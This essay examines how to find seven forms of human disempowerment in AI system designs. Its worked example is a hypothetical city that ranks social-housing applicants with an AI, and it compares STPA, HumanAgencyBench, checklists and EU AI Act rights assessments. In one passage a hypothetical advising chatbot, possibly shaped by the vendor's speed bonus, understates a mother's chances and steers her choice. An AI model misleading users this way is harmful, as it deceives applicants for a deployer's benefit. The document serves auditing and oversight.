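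For whole societies, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and how many major corporate decisions they make. A government could also track the share of its revenue from taxing people's earnings. The trend matters more than the level, because a state that gets half its revenue from taxing earnings but expects that share to fall to a tenth in ten years already has less reason to invest in its citizens' skills.

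## Finding these forms in a system design

An inspector who opens a new system design doesn't know which of the seven forms of disempowerment it contains, if any. Looking only for the most obvious one can mislead, because a weakness in one part of a system often makes another part look sound. The following procedure reduces that risk:

1. List everyone the system affects, including people who never use it.
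2. Draw who decides, who informs whom, who pays whom, and who can stop what.
3. State the comparison case.
4. Ask the diagnostic question for each form, separately for each group on the list.
5. Look for forms that cause or hide one another.
6. For each finding, name the evidence that would confirm it and the evidence that would refute it.

The list should include non-users because an assistant can disempower them even when none of its objectives refer to them. An inspector has to choose the comparison case before asking the questions, since one who chooses it afterwards can pick a case that gives the desired answer. A claim that no evidence could refute should not count as a finding.

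Several people should work on the drawing. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studied Avola, software that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who can get welfare benefits. Its first map came mainly from the city's public register of algorithms, and six people then corrected it. City staff added the politicians who commission and approve the software. Staff of civil society groups added ways to complain through the data protection authority and the courts. Staff of the municipal ombudsman, who mediates between residents and the city, mostly asked questions, such as whether residents know which data the city uses. No benefit claimants took part, so the combined map probably still had gaps.

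### A city that allocates housing with AI

A hypothetical city has 9,600 households waiting for social housing and about 1,200 flats a year to offer them. Until last year, 20 caseworkers scored applications by hand, using a points scheme posted on the office wall. People applied at a counter with a 24-page form, which one in four eligible households never finished.

The city then bought an AI ranking system. Every four weeks, the software gives each household a priority score from 0 to 100. Households list the districts they would accept, and a vacant flat goes to the suitable household with the highest score. The city council's published rules name the factors that should count, such as overcrowding, illness and time spent waiting. The vendor decides how much each factor counts, keeps these weights secret, and can change them in a software update without asking anyone. The city pays the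 vendor a fixed fee, plus a bonus for reducing the time flats stand empty.

Only four caseworkers remain. A score takes effect when one of them approves it, but a caseworker needs a manager's consent to change it. If a household appeals, the same caseworker reviews the score. The city has closed the counter, so people now apply by post, through the city's chatbot, or through an AI agent of their own, which may be free or cost €20 a month. The chatbot works in 30 languages. It collects facts and repeats the council's rules, but gives no advice.

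The people affected include the applicants, their children and the caseworkers. They also include people who need a flat but never apply, charity volunteers who used to help with the form, and existing tenants who want to move somewhere larger.

On the drawing, decisions pass from the council to the vendor, then through the software and the caseworkers to the applicants. Applicants disclose their income, health and family life, and get back a score. The city pays the vendor, partly as a reward for speed. The vendor can change every score at once and a caseworker can delay a single score, but an applicant can't stop anything. The city can end the contract with a year's notice.

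The comparison case is last year's arrangement. Applicants had no direct vote on the rules and no other source of social housing then either, so lacking them now doesn't count as a loss.

### Seven findings

The test results below are invented, like the city.

The vendor holds *unchecked power*. The council can change the rules only by a public vote, which residents can challenge in court. But the vendor could halve the weight given to overcrowding at any time, and a family of six living in two rooms would drop down the list without anyone at city hall knowing why. This finding would be wrong if the city could block updates and had a record of doing so.

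Applicants also *depend on an AI mediator*. In a drill, the inspector switches off the vendor's software for a week and sends in 50 invented applications. None reaches the waiting list by any route, because the software also reads the posted forms. Last year, a clerk could have processed them by hand. People who cannot use the chatbot and have no agent are worst off, since posted forms take five weeks to process even when the software works. The finding would be wrong if staff could still put a household on the list themselves.

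To check for *weaker agents*, the inspector enters the same 100 invented households through the chatbot and through a popular paid agent. All of them belong in the top priority band under the council's rules. The chatbot gets 70 of them into that band, and the paid agent gets 90. The chatbot asks only once whether anyone in the household is disabled, whereas the agent finds hospital letters in its user's email and attaches them. So this form is present, although the stronger agent belongs to a rival applicant, not the landlord. Because flats are scarce, a household that gains a place takes it from another. Last year some applicants had a charity's help and others did not, but a clerk asked everyone the same follow-up questions. Repeating the test with other agents would show whether the gap is specific to one product.

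*Access to knowledge* has become more unequal. Households could once add up their own points, but now they see only a score. The caseworkers and the council don't know the weights behind it either. An applicant needs this knowledge to appeal, the vendor can withhold it, and nobody else can supply it, so the unequal access is a loss of control. The finding would be wrong if most applicants in a sample could correctly explain why their scores had changed.

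*Distorted judgement* is absent from the city's part of the design. The chatbot repeats fixed text and recommends nothing. Testers insisted for 40 messages that pregnant women get a flat within a month, and the chatbot gave the correct rule every time. A single conversation in which it agreed would be reason to reconsider this finding. Applicants' own agents may still mislead them, and the inspector would have to test that separately.

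The caseworkers have a *role without real control*. They receive 2,400 scores a week and have 120 working hours to check them. That allows three minutes per score, but a proper check takes 15. They also can't change the weights or see the reasons for a score, so they meet at most one of the four conditions for control set out by Chin and colleagues. When the inspector plants 100 wrong scores, the caseworkers correct six. If they had corrected 80, the inspector would have to accept that they had real control despite the workload.

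Caseworkers are also *no longer needed* in the way they were. A strike would still stop new scores from taking effect, because the system requires a signature. But last year the city would have had to replace 20 people who knew the points scheme. Now it would need only four newcomers, who could learn to click "approve" in an afternoon. If caseworkers went on strike and the city tried but failed to break the strike, that would be good evidence against this finding. Applicants have not been disempowered in this way, because the city never relied on their work.

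Applicants have gained power in one respect. One in ten eligible households now gives up before finishing an application, down from one in four. Someone who reads only Tigrinya can now apply at midnight and write an appeal without waiting for an interpreter. The city still has only 1,200 flats a year, so households that could already manage the paper form face more competition. But the city now has to consider applications from people whom the form used to exclude.

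Agents might also compare the scores of 500 households and discover that the vendor had changed a weight. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) recommends shared records of harm and joint challenges for people who lack the resources to contest an AI's decisions alone. The inspector should count such comparisons as a further gain only if agents actually make them.

### How the forms hide and reinforce one another

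The city's design document lists three ways to apply, but the vendor's software handled all three, and only the vendor knew this before the drill. An inspector who relied on the document would have recorded little dependence because they would not have known about the shared software. When a finding depends on facts that someone is withholding, the inspector should record it as "unknown", not "absent".

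The caseworkers' signatures also hide the vendor's power. The drawing puts the caseworkers between the software and the applicants, where one would expect a check on the vendor. Only the planted errors show that this check hardly works. The easier application process may also hide the gap between agents, because a household that finds the chatbot pleasant has no reason to suspect that a paid agent would have got it a higher score.

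Some forms also make others worse. Because the weights are secret, caseworkers struggle to tell a wrong score from a surprising but correct one, so they approve nearly everything. They lose practice at scoring, and the city sees little reason to replace those who leave. Eventually nobody can score applications by hand, so the city can't manage without the vendor and is in a weak position to demand the weights. This cycle could develop without anyone planning it, and publishing the weights early would help prevent it.

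### Changing three features

Suppose the city considers three changes, one at a time.

A new contract would require the vendor to publish the weights, and to get the council's approval and give the public 60 days' notice before changing them.

A *shorter review list* would show caseworkers only the scores that had changed by more than five points, about 400 a week, plus 80 others chosen at random. Caseworkers would have 15 minutes to review each one. They could overrule the software without a manager's approval, and a different caseworker would hear each appeal.

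An *advising chatbot* would ask for the same evidence as the paid agents and suggest which districts to list.

| Form | Original design | New contract | Shorter review list | Advising chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked power | Present | Mostly gone | Present | Present |
| Dependence on an AI mediator | Present | Present | Reduced | Present |
| Weaker agent | Present | Probably worse | Present | Nearly gone |
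| Unequal knowledge | Present | Mostly gone | Present | Present |
| Distorted judgement | Absent | Absent | Absent | **Present** |
| Role without real control | Present | Present | Mostly gone | Present |
| No longer being needed | Present | Present | Reduced | Present |

Under the new contract, the vendor could no longer act alone, and households could check their own scores again. The gap between agents would probably widen, because a paid agent could use the published weights to decide which documents to look for. Caseworkers would know what to check but would still have only three minutes per score.

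The shorter review list would restore most of the caseworkers' control. It would also restore some of their leverage, since newcomers could not learn careful scoring in an afternoon, and the city would have people who could score by hand if the software failed. However, caseworkers would rarely see an old error in a score that never changed. Each week they would check 80 of about 2,000 unchanged scores, or 4%. A household whose score was always wrong would have a 4% chance of being checked once every four weeks, so it would wait about 100 weeks on average. It would have to rely on its right to appeal.

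In a repeat of the test with 100 households, the advising chatbot gets 88 into the top band, compared with the paid agent's 90. But it also misleads a mother who wants to stay near her daughter's school, a problem the original design did not have. It tells her that her chance of a flat there is "very low", although six in ten similar households got one within a year. She removes the district from her list, accepts a flat across the river and gives the chatbot five stars.

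The vendor may not have intended to mislead her. It earns a bonus when flats fill quickly, so it may have trained the chatbot on conversations that led to quick acceptances. An inspector could detect the problem by comparing the chances the chatbot gives applicants with the city's letting records. Removing the bonus and showing applicants the real figures would help. But the city would find the problem only if it asked all seven questions again after the change, including the one about distorted judgement, which had raised no concerns before.

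### What other methods would find

*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) is a safety engineering method used in aviation and other hazardous industries. It treats a system as a set of controllers, each meant to keep some process within safe limits. The analyst identifies the losses to prevent, maps who controls what and what feedback they get, looks for *unsafe control actions*, and works out why someone might take them.

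Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, list four kinds of unsafe control action. All four could occur in the housing office:

- A caseworker fails to correct a wrong score.
- A caseworker changes a correct score.
- A correction comes after someone else has got the flat.
- A caseworker freezes an application over a missing document and leaves it frozen after the document arrives.

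The analyst can also turn a hazard into a rule by inverting it, as *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains. For example, the hazard "scores take effect without a proper check" becomes "no score may take effect without a proper check".

STPA is good at finding empty roles. In one scenario de Troya and colleagues constructed for Avola, the software uses outdated records and the caseworker trusts it because it "implements the law", so a resident wrongly loses a benefit. The resident's complaint then goes back to the caseworker responsible for the case. The city did not track error rates, so it might never notice the fault recurring. The researchers identified these possible failures by reasoning, not observation, and found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's fundamental rights.

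The method can also show how one form leads to another. Barrett and colleagues describe controllers who know they should switch a system off but are unwilling to because they depend on it. The housing office would be in that position if nobody there could score by hand.

STPA can produce useful results quickly. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects that, if found earlier, would probably have let Google prevent at least four major incidents.

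The results depend on which losses the analyst lists at the start. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts STPA to AI and considers a more diverse range of harms. But if nobody lists "caseworkers lose their leverage", the analyst has no reason to look for it. Analysts use STPA to check whether the controllers are in control, so a system could also satisfy every safety rule while applicants had no say in any of them. Barrett and colleagues' own analysis is narrower still. It leaves out interactions among several AI agents, people who use AI to help them control something, and the management and regulation above them, all of which are present in the housing design.

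### Testing the assistant alone

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI assistants support human agency, defined as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by taking action. An AI model wrote 500 simulated user messages for each of six behaviours, and another model scored the replies by deducting points from ten for each fault. The table gives average scores for 25 models, all from 2025 or earlier, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

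| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | States an unusual value, such as a liking for palindromes, that conflicts with an ordinary benefit such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a long paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
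| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without being told the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

Newer models did not consistently score higher. Four of the latest scored between 62% and 81% on asking clarifying questions, while 12 older ones scored under 10%. But on social boundaries, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored around 90%, while its later Claude 4 Sonnet scored only 12.7%. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall, yet scored lowest on avoiding value manipulation. Developers therefore can't assume that a more capable model will better support users' agency.

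People disagree about what such support looks like. When 468 people rated some of the replies, the AI judge's agreement with their average rating was 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement. Individual raters' agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. The AI judge was closer to the average opinion than a typical person was, but the average opinion could still be wrong. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers against treating the scores as a target.

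The test of clarifying questions could have exposed the housing chatbot's failure to ask about hospital letters, and the test of important decisions might penalise the advising chatbot for choosing a district on someone's behalf. Neither would reveal that it understated the mother's chances, nor would the test of misinformation, which checks only whether an assistant corrects a user's false claim. The benchmark also uses single messages in English, whereas the chatbot holds long conversations in 30 languages. Since the benchmark examines only the assistant, it can't detect the vendor's secret weights or the caseworkers' lack of time.

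### Short checklists and legal assessments

A much quicker scheme has three criteria. *Dependency* is how much the system relies on people to function, *legibility* is whether they can understand it and deal with it effectively, and *contestability* is whether they can oppose it or replace it with something better. Dependency here is the reverse of the applicants' dependence on the chatbot, so a low level is the warning sign. In the housing office, the scheme would identify the replaceable caseworkers, the secret weights and the weak appeals. It would probably miss the gap between agents, because the system could be equally legible and contestable for two applicants whose agents differ in skill. The scheme is useful for deciding which designs need a full inspection.

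From December 2027, EU law will require a more formal check. Article 27 of the AI Act, reproduced in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, requires public bodies, among others, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use certain high-risk systems. The ranking software would probably count as high-risk because it helps decide who gets public assistance. The city would have to describe how, how long and how often it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, and the specific risks to them. It would also have to describe the human oversight and what it will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. It would then report the results to a regulator. The Act's oversight duties for such systems start at the same time.

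The requirement to consider everyone the system is likely to affect is valuable because it can draw attention to non-users. But the city could truthfully describe its oversight as "four caseworkers approve every score" without mentioning the three minutes. The city is also only required to update the assessment when it considers part of it out of date, so if the vendor secretly changed the weights, the city would not know to update it.

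Avola shows that a completed assessment may contain little information. The Dutch city had used an earlier national form, which included a question about how it measured errors. It answered that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". The public register recorded only that the city had done the assessment. The EU's AI Office is to produce a standard questionnaire for the new assessments. Specific questions about error rates and workloads would make such answers harder to give.

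The next table gives estimates of what an analyst would find through ordinary use of each method on the original housing design with the advising chatbot added. A determined analyst could find more with any of the methods.

| Form | STPA | HumanAgencyBench | Three-question scheme | Rights assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked power | Yes, if the map includes the vendor's contract | No | Partly | Partly |
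| Dependence on an AI mediator | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Weaker agent | No | Partly | No | No |
| Unequal knowledge | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Distorted judgement | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Role without real control | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| No longer being needed | No | No | Yes | No |

### What only monitoring can reveal

A design document can state that caseworkers make the final decision, but it can't show the conditions in which they make it. A participant in the Avola study pointed out this gap in the public register. Caseworkers might be short of time, or have to justify every disagreement with the software to staff who check their work. To find this out, an inspector would have to watch caseworkers work and ask them about it in private.

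Usage figures also need interpretation. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* notes that many proposed measures of AI adoption don't distinguish empowering uses from disempowering ones, and suggests adding evidence such as interviews. If the share of applicants with a paid agent rises from 10% to 50%, they may value the help, or they may be paying €20 a month because they fear falling behind. Chat logs could provide some evidence about reliance, though they contain only what people choose to type. On the scale used by Sharma and colleagues, habitual checking counts as mild reliance, and distress when the AI is unavailable counts as moderate.

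A design that passes every test can still get worse. Barrett and colleagues note that controls often weaken over time, as organisations grow complacent when nothing goes wrong or rely on an outdated understanding of the system. They recommend regular audits, plus checks whenever someone changes the system. The housing office could plant a new set of wrong scores every six months and after each software update, and repeat the test of agents whenever a popular new agent appears.

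People who never apply leave no score, complaint or chat log. The ombudsman staff in the Avola study were more interested in how the system affected residents than in how it worked, and one described the meeting between resident and caseworker as "the only human connection" on the map. The invented city removed that meeting when it closed its counter. To find people who need a flat but have not applied, it will have to send someone to ask at shelters, hospitals and food banks.
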